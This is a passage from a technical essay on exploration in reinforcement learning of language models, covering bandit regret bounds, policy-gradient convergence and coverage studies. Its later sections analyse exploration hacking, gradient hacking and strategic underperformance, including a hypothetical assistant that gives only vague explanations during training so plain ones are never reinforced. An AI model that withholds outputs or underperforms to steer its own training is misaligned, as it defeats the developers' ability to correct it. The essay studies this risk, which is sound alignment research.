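Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For a single prompt, the length of the expected gradient is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the model's own replies. The constant depends on the network and on the length of the replies. If all the likely replies score about the same, the gradient nearly vanishes, even if a much better reply exists.

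In the two-action example, the standard deviation is about 0.001, and raising it to the power of two-thirds gives a limit of 0.01. The gradient is 0.000001, well within that limit. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the combination of softmax with the goal of maximising reward. Supervised training needn't have this problem. If someone showed the policy the good action and trained it to make that action more likely, the gradient would be 1 − p, which is almost 1 at the start, and about 148 updates would be enough.

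Developers could use a larger step size in the two-action example, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A step large enough to help with one prompt could overshoot badly on others where the rewards do vary. Many developers use optimisers such as Adam that rescale gradients automatically. However, Razin and colleagues point out that this rescaling applies to a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt whose rewards barely vary still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

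In practice, developers also have to estimate the gradient from samples. Suppose they draw 16 actions at a time and score each against the group's average, much as in the variant that Lambert describes. If all 16 are bad, every score is 0 and so is the average, so no action is strengthened or weakened. The chance that a group contains at least one good action is about 16 in a million, or 1 in 62,500. So on average the developers train on about 62,500 groups before they get any signal, and in 37% of runs they still have none after that many groups.

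The first success doesn't help much either. The group's average is now 1/16, so the good action gets a score of about +0.94 and each bad one gets −0.06. If the developers average the update over the group and keep the step size at 0.1, the logit rises by about 0.006. The good action's probability goes from 1 in a million to about 1.006 in a million, so the wait for the next success is almost as long as the wait for the first.

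A group of 16 perfect replies would also give no signal, because every score would equal the average. Developers therefore can't tell from a missing signal whether the policy has found the best action or has never tried it. Unlike the assistant in the earlier example, which kept answering immediately because that choice had earned a point, this policy stays with an action that has never earned anything.

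### An algorithm that doesn't need to sample the good action

In the cases so far, a learner with bandit feedback has had to sample the good action before it could make much progress. The bandit algorithm EXP3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation) is an important exception, because it can move towards a good action without sampling it.

EXP3 works with losses, which here are 1 minus the reward. After each round, the update rule in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) divides the loss of the action taken by that action's probability and shrinks the action's weight accordingly. It doesn't change the other weights.

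In the two-action example, EXP3 almost always takes the bad action at first. The bad action has a loss of 1, so its weight shrinks by a factor of about 1.105 each time. The good action's weight doesn't change, but its share of the total grows at the same rate as under full feedback. After 92 rounds, the good action's probability has risen from one in a million to about 1%, although there is only about a 10% chance that EXP3 has taken it even once. The probability reaches one half after about 138 rounds.

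This works because EXP3 uses absolute losses. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024) writes the same estimate in terms of rewards. In that form, any action EXP3 doesn't take gets an estimated reward of 1, the highest possible, so an action that is tried and earns less than 1 loses probability relative to all the untried ones. The importance-weighted reward estimate in the previous calculation gives untried actions 0. If the bad action also earns 0, the two actions' estimates are equal and the probabilities don't change. Both methods are unbiased, but only the loss version shifts probability toward untried actions before the first success.

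Scoring replies against their group's average removes the information that EXP3 uses. Sixteen equally bad replies all score zero, however bad they are. Using absolute losses in a policy gradient method wouldn't restore the effect. If the bad action scored −1 and the good action 0, each sample of the bad action would raise the good action's logit by only 0.1 × p, or 0.0000001 at first. The good action's probability would again take about 10 million updates to reach one half.

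EXP3 also has a weakness when it does sample an unlikely action. Suppose the good action's reward is 0.9, so its loss is 0.1, and EXP3 takes it when its probability is 0.001. The estimated loss is 0.1 divided by 0.001, which is 100. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm cuts the good action's weight by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Errors like this average out across many runs, but they can ruin a single run. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2024) notes that EXP3's regret can grow in proportion to T with some probability, essentially because its loss estimates have high variance. A developer who deploys one system has reason to care about this risk, even if the expected regret is low.

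The remedy in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* includes forced exploration. Its Exp3.P algorithm makes a small share of its choices uniformly at random and slightly biases its estimates in favour of rarely tried actions. With two actions and a million rounds, its settings give each action a probability of at least 0.0006 in every round, so each is tried at least about 600 times on average. The policy that takes the good action with a probability of one in a million would try it once on average. The comparison gives a sense of how much a system might have to act randomly "for exploration" to support a bound.

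### The number of possible actions

The two-action example also makes EXP3 look better than it would with more actions, because there is only one bad action to rule out. When there are many bad actions, weight taken from one mostly goes to others that are just as bad. EXP3 can avoid searching for the good action only by trying the bad ones and ruling them out, which is as slow as searching when there are enough of them.

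For losses between 0 and 1, the standard bound on the regret of exponential weights with full feedback is √(2T ln K), where T is the number of rounds and K is the number of actions. The bound for EXP3 is √(2KT ln K). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* attributes the extra factor of √K to seeing one score per round instead of all of them. The following table gives both bounds for a million rounds, in which the greatest possible total loss is also a million.

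| Number of actions (K) | Bound with full feedback | Bound for EXP3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 3,700 | 118,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,300 | over 1,000,000 |
| 10⁴⁷⁰ | 46,500 | over 1,000,000 |

The last row corresponds to a single prompt that arrives a million times and has 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. With full feedback, the regret would still be below 5% of the greatest possible loss. With bandit feedback, the bound becomes informative only after about 10⁴⁷³ rounds. A better algorithm wouldn't help much, since the 2012 survey shows that every bandit algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order √(KT) over a long enough run.

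These bounds fit Christiano's statement that regret is typically linear when a system has to try each option. The number of rounds EXP3 needs to bring its average regret below a given level grows slightly faster than K. With full feedback, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of K.

Christiano's essay compares whole strategies, which can take fewer than one trial per strategy. If 500 strategies would all have given the same reply to a prompt, trying that reply once gives information about all of them. EXP4, an extension of EXP3, uses this. With N strategies and K possible actions, its regret is at most √(2KT ln N), so the bound depends on the number of strategies only through its logarithm. This is one of the intermediate cases that Christiano mentions. But the bound still grows with the square root of the number of actions, and the main difficulty with text is that this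 number is so large.

Worst-case bounds also treat all replies as unrelated, which is far too pessimistic for language. Many replies differ only in wording, and a prompt usually has more than one good reply. The 2012 survey describes a model by Mannor and Shamir in which trying one action also reveals the losses of similar ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret then depends on the size of the largest set of actions in which no action reveals another's loss. If the 10⁴⁷⁰ replies fell into 1,000 groups, and trying one reply revealed the losses of its whole group, the problem would be about as hard as one with 1,000 actions.

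A neural network's ability to generalise could reduce the exploration needed in a similar way, but only if trying the replies it already favours gives information about the better ones. A network that receives rewards for a hundred polite guesses may learn how to phrase a guess, but if it has never admitted that it doesn't know, it may not learn anything about whether to do so. For text, the exception that EXP3 provides therefore doesn't remove the need for exploration. The bound can hold only if the policy tries good replies, or replies informative about them, far more often than blind search would.

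### The cost of a missed action

Low stakes don't make up for missing exploration. Suppose a policy has settled on an output that is worth 0.1ρ less than the output of the aligned model M*, where ρ is the stake per decision. If the policy never tries the better output, it loses 0.1ρ at every decision, or 100,000ρ over a million decisions. With immediate feedback (k = 1) and a constant of 1, Christiano's bound would allow only ρ√T, or 1,000ρ.

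| Decisions (T) | Loss if the policy never tries the better output | Christiano's bound, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10ρ | 10ρ |
| 10,000 | 1,000ρ | 100ρ |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000ρ | 1,000ρ |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000ρ | 10,000ρ |

The gap is smaller if the problem affects only some inputs. If the policy misses the better output on one input in a hundred, the average loss is 0.001ρ per decision. After a million decisions, the total is 1,000ρ, which just reaches the bound. After a hundred million, it is 100,000ρ, ten times the bound. With any fixed average loss, the total eventually exceeds a bound that grows with the square root of T.

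The policy could find the better output with very little regret if it tried it deliberately. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* analyses a simple method in which a learner tries two actions equally often for a while, then keeps the one that did better. The analysis assumes that the learner knows the gap between the two actions and the total number of decisions, but not which action is better. With noisy scores, a gap of 0.1ρ and a million decisions, the learner would explore for about 3,700 decisions. Its total expected regret, including the small risk of choosing wrongly, would be at most about 204ρ. Its regret would be roughly 500 times as large if it never tried the better output.

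Comparing the policy with the "best learnable model" could remove this shortfall from the regret, as it could for the policy stuck in the higher valley. But the people who rely on the system still lose 0.1ρ at every decision, whether the policy misses the better output by accident or avoids it on purpose.

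## Does ordinary training try enough?

A policy can miss a better output even when the reward is accurate and nothing in the policy works against training. How long it misses that output depends on the training algorithm and the starting model. Theorists have studied the algorithm in small, idealised problems, and since 2025 several groups have measured what reinforcement learning finds when it is used to train language models.

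### How fast does policy gradient converge?

In the most favourable case, the policy has a separate logit for every action in every state, and the algorithm knows the exact gradient. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that softmax policy gradient then eventually reaches the optimum, provided that training sometimes starts in each of the states. Their proof gives no rate. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied one. For a problem with a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, they showed that the policy's shortfall after t updates is at most

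`5/(c²t)`

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. The total regret over T updates is at most √(5T)/c.

This looks like the bound in the derivation, DG√T, with √5/c in place of DG. The factor 1/c is absent from Christiano's target, and it greatly affects how soon the bound becomes useful.

| Lowest probability of the best action (c) | Updates until the bound falls to 10% of the greatest possible loss |
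|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 5 million |
| 0.1% | 500 million |
| One in a million | 500 trillion |

These are upper limits, and real runs can be much faster. In the earlier two-action example, the time grew with 1/p rather than 1/p². Mei and colleagues show that c never falls below 1/K if all K actions start out equally likely.

From other starting points, c can fall during training. In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially takes the worst action 94% of the time. If it initially takes the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, it gets close to the optimum within 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, it needs more than 7,000 updates.

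Each update changes an action's logit in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. From the bad start, the second-best action is five times as likely as the best one and almost as good, so the first update raises its logit more than four times as much as the best action's. As the second-best action becomes more likely, the average reward climbs towards 0.9. The best action's advantage shrinks to about 0.1, and its probability drops before eventually recovering.

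With two actions and exact gradients, the probability of choosing the good action never falls. Adding a third action that is merely decent can keep that probability low for thousands of updates. An AI system will usually have some passable way of doing a task, so the three-action case is probably more realistic.

Convergence can be far slower when actions also determine which state comes next. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state. The policy starts by choosing uniformly, training starts in every state equally often, and the gradients are exact. Even so, to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, the algorithm needs at least about

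`(1/η) × S^(2^(b/(1 − γ)))`

updates. Here η is the learning rate, S is the number of states and b is a constant. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The exponent itself grows exponentially with that number.

The states in this problem form a chain, and the training time for each state is at least about the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. This is compatible with the rate that Mei and colleagues proved, because c can become extremely small in such a chain.

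Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, avoids this worst case. Agarwal and colleagues showed that it comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states and actions there are. For a softmax policy, natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on the action's advantage, just as exponential weights does. But the result assumes access to the advantage of every action, including those the policy hardly ever takes. Developers of language models don't have this full feedback.

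### States that the policy rarely reaches

The condition that training must start in every state reflects a problem that *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) described much earlier. Its example is a row of n states with a goal at one end, where one action in each state moves the agent towards the goal and two move it away. A policy that picks actions at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to get from the far end to the goal. For n = 50, this is about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps, or more than a century at a million steps per second. Until the agent first reaches the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

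Training can also make a state rarer. Their second example has only two states, and learning in the first makes the policy more likely to stay there. The share of time it spends in the second state falls from 20% to as little as one in ten million, so it almost stops learning what to do there. The average reward plateaus for a long time.

Agarwal and colleagues measure this difficulty with the distribution mismatch coefficient. For each state, they divide the share of time that an optimal policy spends there by the probability that training starts there, then take the largest of these ratios. If the optimal policy spends 20% of its time in a state where 0.1% of training episodes start, the ratio for that state is 200. For one basic form of policy gradient, their upper bound on the number of updates needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so the bound is 40,000 times larger when the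 coefficient is 200 than when it is 1. If training never starts in a state that the optimal policy uses, the coefficient is infinite.

They also show that a tiny gradient is poor evidence of success when the coefficient is large. In a chain of 102 states, a policy that picks the right action slightly less than a quarter of the time in each state is far from optimal, but its gradient has a length of at most about one trillionth, so a developer who watched only the gradient would conclude that training had finished.

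Christiano's derivation avoids this coefficient because its definition of utility assumes that the decisions after each output are aligned. In the row of states, a single step towards the goal would score well under that definition, because an aligned successor would go on to reach the goal. The same step would not score well under ordinary rewards, which depend on what the current policy does next, because that policy moves back away from the goal.

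Both ways of counting follow from the performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford. The lemma expresses the performance gap between two policies as a sum over the states that one of them visits, and it works with either policy's states. Christiano sums over the states that the actual system visits, which appear in training. If developers can't score a step by how well a better policy would do after it, they need data from the states that the better policy would visit.

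### Coverage in language models

A language model writing a solution is much like the agent in the row of states. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the reward often comes only at the end. If a solution takes ten correct choices and the model has a 10% chance of making each one, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts. At 50% per choice it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and at 90% about once in three.

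Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, raises these probabilities. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) examines the pretrained model's role in exploration. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that the pretrained model assigns to high-quality responses, and states that coverage is "necessary and sufficient" for the success of both later training and best-of-N, a method that draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

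In best-of-N sampling, if 10% of a model's responses are good, 50 draws include at least one good response 99.5% of the time. If one response in 100,000 is good, 50 draws include one about 0.05% of the time, and even a perfect scorer can't select a good response that wasn't drawn.

*The Coverage Principle* also explains why pretraining tends to produce good coverage. Next-token prediction implicitly pushes a model towards it, and coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy, the average prediction loss that developers usually monitor. But sufficient coverage doesn't guarantee quick learning. In the example with three actions, the best action started with a probability of 1%, which is plenty for best-of-N, but policy gradient still needed more than 7,000 updates.

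Researchers usually measure coverage with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses succeeds. If each response to a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

`pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

If a model's chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is 1%, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92%. Researchers average pass@k over many problems. With k = 1, the average is the model's ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it measures the share of problems the model can solve at all, leaving out those where p is far below 1/k.

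Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. A model with an independent 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt scores 10% at k = 1 and 99.9% at k = 64. If training turned it into a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it would score 50% at every k. Its single-attempt accuracy would be five times as high, but its coverage at k = 64 would fall by half.

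### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found something like this in practice. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs tests on code and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This is a good test of exploration because the reward is close to perfect, so a bad objective can't easily explain a failure. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

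The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

A base model with hundreds of attempts may just guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 questions with fewer than 5% of its attempts right on each. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. Programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a guess would have to pass every test.

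Their stronger claim is that all the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models. The direct evidence is thin. They showed that a base model assigned high probability to its trained counterpart's responses, but they checked this on only two problems, with 16 responses each. Taken literally, the claim is also trivial, because softmax gives every possible response some probability. To be informative, it has to specify how many attempts the base model gets.

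Training usually samples only a few responses per prompt. Yue and colleagues drew eight in their own runs. A solution with a probability of 1 in 256 has a 63% chance of appearing in the 256 samples used for pass@256, but only about a 3% chance of appearing in a group of eight. Raising the group size to 32 improved pass@k slightly, though the base model still scored higher at large k. The choice among the six algorithms they compared also made little difference. On new problems of the same kind, every trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

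Other researchers argue that longer training, or training in areas where the base model is weak, does produce new abilities. Their main example is ProRL (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025), a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning that uses several measures to keep the policy exploring. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested models from this recipe and several others. Liu and three other contributors to ProRL also worked on that study, so the two sides of the dispute share some researchers.

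Wu and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model question by question. They drew up to 8,192 responses per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained in training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
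| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion, mathematics only, 256 responses) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these changes are due to luck. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average would fail to solve it in about 37% of tests of that size, so even two tests of the same model would show gains and losses. But luck alone would make the gains and losses roughly equal, so it could explain 16 against 23 but not 48 against 175.

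The gains are real too, at least on some tasks. An earlier ProRL model still beat the base model on three types of puzzle at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues report. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model had missed, 39 of them outside mathematics. The base model had missed 841 questions in all, so the trained model solved about 6% of them. For OLMo 2, the figure is about 12%. Gains make up such a small share of the successes partly because a strong base model leaves few questions to gain.

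More often, training raised the success rate on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, and both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

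Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same problems. Supervised training on worked solutions kept or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The base model could therefore have learned more from those problems than it did from its own samples. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions.

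*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to the question in the title of Yue and colleagues' paper. A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, could plausibly let a model learn to solve progressively harder problems. Success on easier problems would make the steps needed for harder ones more likely, until solutions to the harder ones began to appear in the model's samples. This would still depend on coverage, but at each level the model would only need to cover solutions at the next.

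These experiments do not show that reinforcement learning has a fixed limit. They used open models and particular training methods, and Yue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning discovered new strategies in Go and video games. They suggest that language may be harder because there are so many possible outputs, and that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might help.

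### Falling entropy

A policy that tries fewer things has lower entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain and ln n if n outcomes are equally likely. Wu and colleagues cite Ganqu Cui and others (2025), who report that policy entropy falls sharply early in this kind of training.

The update rule gives a reason to expect such a fall. Suppose two approaches to a problem both earn full reward, and the policy uses one 10% of the time and the other 1%. Their advantages are equal, but the first approach's logit rises ten times as fast because the policy uses it ten times as often. The rarer approach therefore becomes less likely relative to the common one, even though both earn the same reward.

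Entropy can be misleading if developers measure it only token by token. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question and also measured the entropy of the final answers. For ProRL, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, roughly a change from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. Token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, so the model varied its wording more even though its answers became more alike.

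More concentrated answers are desirable when a question has one correct answer. The concern is that the policy stops reaching some solutions, and lost entropy explains only some of these cases. Yue and colleagues flattened a trained model's probabilities by raising its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

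Many developers add an entropy bonus to the reward. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, this bonus makes the shortfall shrink exponentially with the number of updates t, rather than like 1/t, though the policy converges to a slightly different optimum. They caution that the bonus doesn't solve the exploration problem, because it encourages randomness regardless of what the learner still doesn't know.

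### How much coverage does the low-stakes argument need?

Lost coverage isn't in itself a problem for the low-stakes argument, because regret depends on the system's average performance. That is closer to pass@1, which rose in these experiments. A company is better off with a model that solves 42% of its problems instead of 26%, even if the model can no longer solve some rare problems in 256 attempts.

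Lost coverage matters when the inputs later change and the system has to adapt through retraining. If earlier training has made the system much less likely to produce the outputs that the new inputs require, it takes longer to sample them and accumulates regret in the meantime. In one training run that Wu and colleagues followed, the share of olympiad problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell from 88% to just under 80% over 300 steps. An argument that relies on training continuing for as long as the system runs has to allow for many more steps than that.

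The exploration assumption therefore holds to a degree that has to be measured. It is close to true when the starting model already produces good outputs fairly often, because training then makes them reliable. It becomes less accurate as those outputs become rarer. Reinforcement learning found solutions to only a small share of the questions that the starting model had missed in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

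None of these studies measured coverage of aligned outputs. Coverage is probably good for simple ones. People often write that they don't know something or ask what a request means, so a pretrained model is likely to do so often enough for training to reinforce it. Coverage is more doubtful for aligned outputs that require unusual skill, such as a plain explanation of a plan that few people could follow.

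Developers can estimate coverage before training by drawing many outputs and counting the good ones. This works for mathematics and code, where a program can check each output. For other tasks, someone has to judge thousands of outputs to find the few good ones. The estimate also assumes that the policy samples the same way whether or not its outputs will be used to train it.

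## What changes when the policy decides what to try?

A policy that can predict how training will respond to its outputs may sample differently during training than before it. Suppose an assistant can explain its plans to its operators plainly or vaguely, and an accurate reward gives plain explanations 1 and vague ones 0. The operators sample a thousand explanations before training and find that half are plain, so coverage looks excellent. If the assistant gives only vague explanations once training begins, training never has a plain one to reinforce.

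### Two conditions

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, define exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of training. "Strategically" here means that the policy chooses its outputs based on how it predicts they will affect training.

Their formal definition starts from a set of target policies, the ones that developers hope training will reach. An output counts as a target output for a prompt if some target policy would produce it with reasonably high probability. A policy outside the set is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions:

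1. On a non-negligible share of the training prompts, it produces target outputs with extremely low probability. The samples rarely contain one, so the gradient estimates give almost no push towards the target policies.
2. It has the latent ability to produce them. Either it often does so when the prompt has a similar meaning but different wording, or a policy with nearly the same parameters often does so on the original prompts.

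Exploration hacking requires a latent ability that a merely incapable model lacks. If the assistant explains itself plainly once in a million attempts during training, but half the time when someone words the request differently, it has the ability. It lacks the ability if no rewording or small change to its parameters produces a plain explanation. The training records look the same in both cases, because both produce groups of vague explanations with equal scores, which give no training signal.

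The formal conditions don't require the policy to be strategic, so a clumsy policy could meet them too. Language models sometimes answer a question in one wording and fail in another without any strategy. Jang and colleagues present their tests of latent ability as possible heuristics and invite better ones. The cause affects where the regret occurs but not how large it is. A strategic policy leaves gaps exactly where training would change it, whereas accidental gaps have no particular relation to what developers want to change.

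Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* describes a related case, in which a policy deliberately fails to learn a new ability. The case falls outside the formal definition because the policy has no latent ability to hide, but the exploration assumption still fails.

Jang and colleagues also include policies that earn as much reward as the target policies while avoiding the behaviour developers intended. In Christiano's derivation, such a policy would be a problem with the reward rather than with exploration, because if the reward equals the true utility, a policy that earns as much as the aligned model M* has zero regret.

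### Gradient hacking

In *Gradient hacking* (2019), Hubinger describes a more speculative possibility, in which a system with its own goal computes its outputs in a way that keeps gradient descent from changing that goal. The loss at nearby parameter settings depends on how the network works internally, so the network could in principle make small changes to its goal raise the loss.

Exploration hacking works by changing the training data, so unlike gradient hacking, it couldn't happen in supervised training, where the data are fixed. The update rule operates normally, but on unrepresentative samples.

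Ngo originally used one name for both in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* and later separated them. He doubts that gradient hacking works as Hubinger describes. He expects few local optima because neural networks have so many parameters, and without local optima, gradient descent eventually changes the parameters responsible for the interference. A commenter on Hubinger's post reports trying, in a small experiment, to protect a deliberate error in a digit classifier from further training. The training corrected the error, though the commenter hadn't tried very hard to prevent this.

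Exploration hacking requires much less, because the policy only has to avoid actions it knows would earn more reward. Ngo points out that training won't reinforce those actions until random exploration finds them, "which could take a very long time".

The two-action example shows why training offers so little resistance. With a single logit, the expected update towards the good action is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking it. A policy that makes the good action rare therefore also shrinks the updates that would make it more common. By contrast, when a system performs badly on examples that training does see, as in one of Ngo's cases of gradient hacking, there is an error for the gradient to correct at every step.

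### Who chooses the samples?

The regret bounds for gradient descent and EXP3 hold against an adversary that controls only the losses, so they don't necessarily hold against a strategic policy that decides which actions to try. In these theorems, the algorithm sets the probability of each action, and the adversary can't stop it from trying one. Exp3.P, for instance, keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum, however badly that action has scored.

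In on-policy training, developers choose the update rule, but the policy sets the probability of trying each action. The policy being evaluated therefore also determines which alternatives training can compare it with.

| Setting | What determines the scores | What determines which actions get a score |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit theory | An adversary | The algorithm |
| Prediction with expert advice | The outcome, once known | Every expert gets a score |
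| On-policy training | The developers' reward | The policy in training |

The theorems about softmax policy gradient do apply when the policy itself sets the probabilities. They remain true if the policy is uncooperative, but their guarantees become too weak to be useful. The regret bound that Mei and colleagues proved is proportional to 1/c, where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had, so it guarantees very little when c is close to zero. In ordinary training, c depends on the starting model and on chance events during training. A strategic policy would make c tiny by giving very low probability to the outputs that developers want to strengthen.

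### A strategic expert

Uncooperative candidates are much less of a problem in prediction. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) describes the standard procedure, weighted majority, with opinion pollsters as its motivating example. In each round, several experts predict an event, and a forecaster combines their predictions, giving more weight to experts with better records. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster scores every expert against it, including those whose advice carried no weight, and multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is the learning rate.

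In the randomised version, the forecaster's expected loss is at most

`(1 + η)m + (ln n)/η`

where n is the number of experts and m is the total loss of the best one. If there are ten experts, the best loses 100 points and η is 0.1, the forecaster loses at most about 133 points. The other nine experts can predict whatever they like without breaking this bound.

In *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) study a forecaster with two experts. One is honest, and the other knows every outcome in advance and tries to make the forecaster lose. Suppose the honest expert is always right and the malicious one always lies. They start with equal weights, and after each lie the forecaster halves the malicious expert's weight and rescales both weights to sum to 1. The forecaster's loss in each round equals the malicious expert's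 weight, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. The total loss stays below 1.27 over any number of rounds.

The assistant loses 1 point for every vague explanation. If it never gives a plain one during training, its losses compare with the forecaster's as follows.

| Round | Liar's weight | Forecaster's total loss | Assistant's probability of being vague | Assistant's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
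| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 1.20 | 100% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.26 | 100% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 1.26 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

The liar loses influence because the outcome becomes known whatever the liar says. The assistant's operators, however, can see that a vague explanation scored badly, but the score doesn't give them a better one to reinforce.

A malicious expert can still do lasting damage if the honest one is sometimes wrong. The malicious expert can regain weight by telling the truth in those rounds, then use that weight to mislead the forecaster again. If the honest expert is right 90% of the time, a forecaster who followed it alone would lose 0.10 per round. Under the halving rule, the results of Bayraktar and colleagues imply that the highest long-run average loss a malicious expert can force is between 0.115 and 0.19. They also prove that an adaptive version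 of the algorithm is asymptotically optimal for the forecaster. Under either version, the malicious expert has to predict accurately to regain influence.

The forecaster's guarantee is also limited when experts hold back what they know, because it compares the forecaster with the experts' reports, which may differ from their beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give the example of an expert who believes an event has a 49% chance. If the forecaster scores predictions by their absolute error, the expert maximises its expected weight by reporting 0%. They show that with this score, no natural algorithm can make average regret vanish relative to the experts' true beliefs. Under different assumptions, *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents low-regret algorithms that give experts who look only one step ahead no reason to misreport.

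Even in prediction, a low-regret forecaster may do only about as well as the best of several poor experts. The lying expert in the example does little damage because an honest expert is also present. On-policy training has no second, honest assistant whose explanations it could use instead.

### Do Christiano's replies still work?

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano gives three reasons for expecting something like a regret bound for neural networks. They concern training that fails to find the best parameters, but he doesn't discuss the possibility that the policy itself causes the failure.

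Christiano argues that poor optimisation hurts the aligned and unaligned models alike, so it doesn't add to regret. This holds for general weaknesses but not for selective ones. Suppose each request is worth up to 100 points, and poor optimisation lowers both models' scores by 5 points on every request, so these losses cancel. Now suppose the actual system also withholds its better outputs on 2% of requests and loses another 40 points on each. M* doesn't withhold anything, so this loss doesn't cancel. It averages 0.8 points per request, or 800,000 points over a million requests. With immediate feedback and a constant of 1, Christiano's bound would allow only 100,000.

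He also argues that any satisfactory alignment scheme must explain why M* isn't much harder to find than an unaligned model. But M* can be very close to the current policy without training ever reaching it. One test for latent ability checks for a policy with nearly the same parameters that often produces the target outputs. If M* is such a policy, it easily meets premise 7 of the derivation, that M* is not too far from where training starts. Supervised training on a few plain explanations might reach it quickly, while training on the assistant's own vague explanations wouldn't move towards it. Any account of why M* is easy to find therefore has to specify which data the search uses.

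His suggestion to compare the system with the "best learnable model" fares worst. Suppose two assistants have the same abilities. One gives plain explanations 5% of the time at first, and training raises its average score to 0.95. The other withholds them, and its average stays at 0. If "learnable" means "reachable by training on the policy's own samples", the best learnable model scores 0.95 for the first assistant and 0 for the second. Both assistants then have little regret per decision in the long run, but the second does because withholding explanations lowered the score it is compared with.

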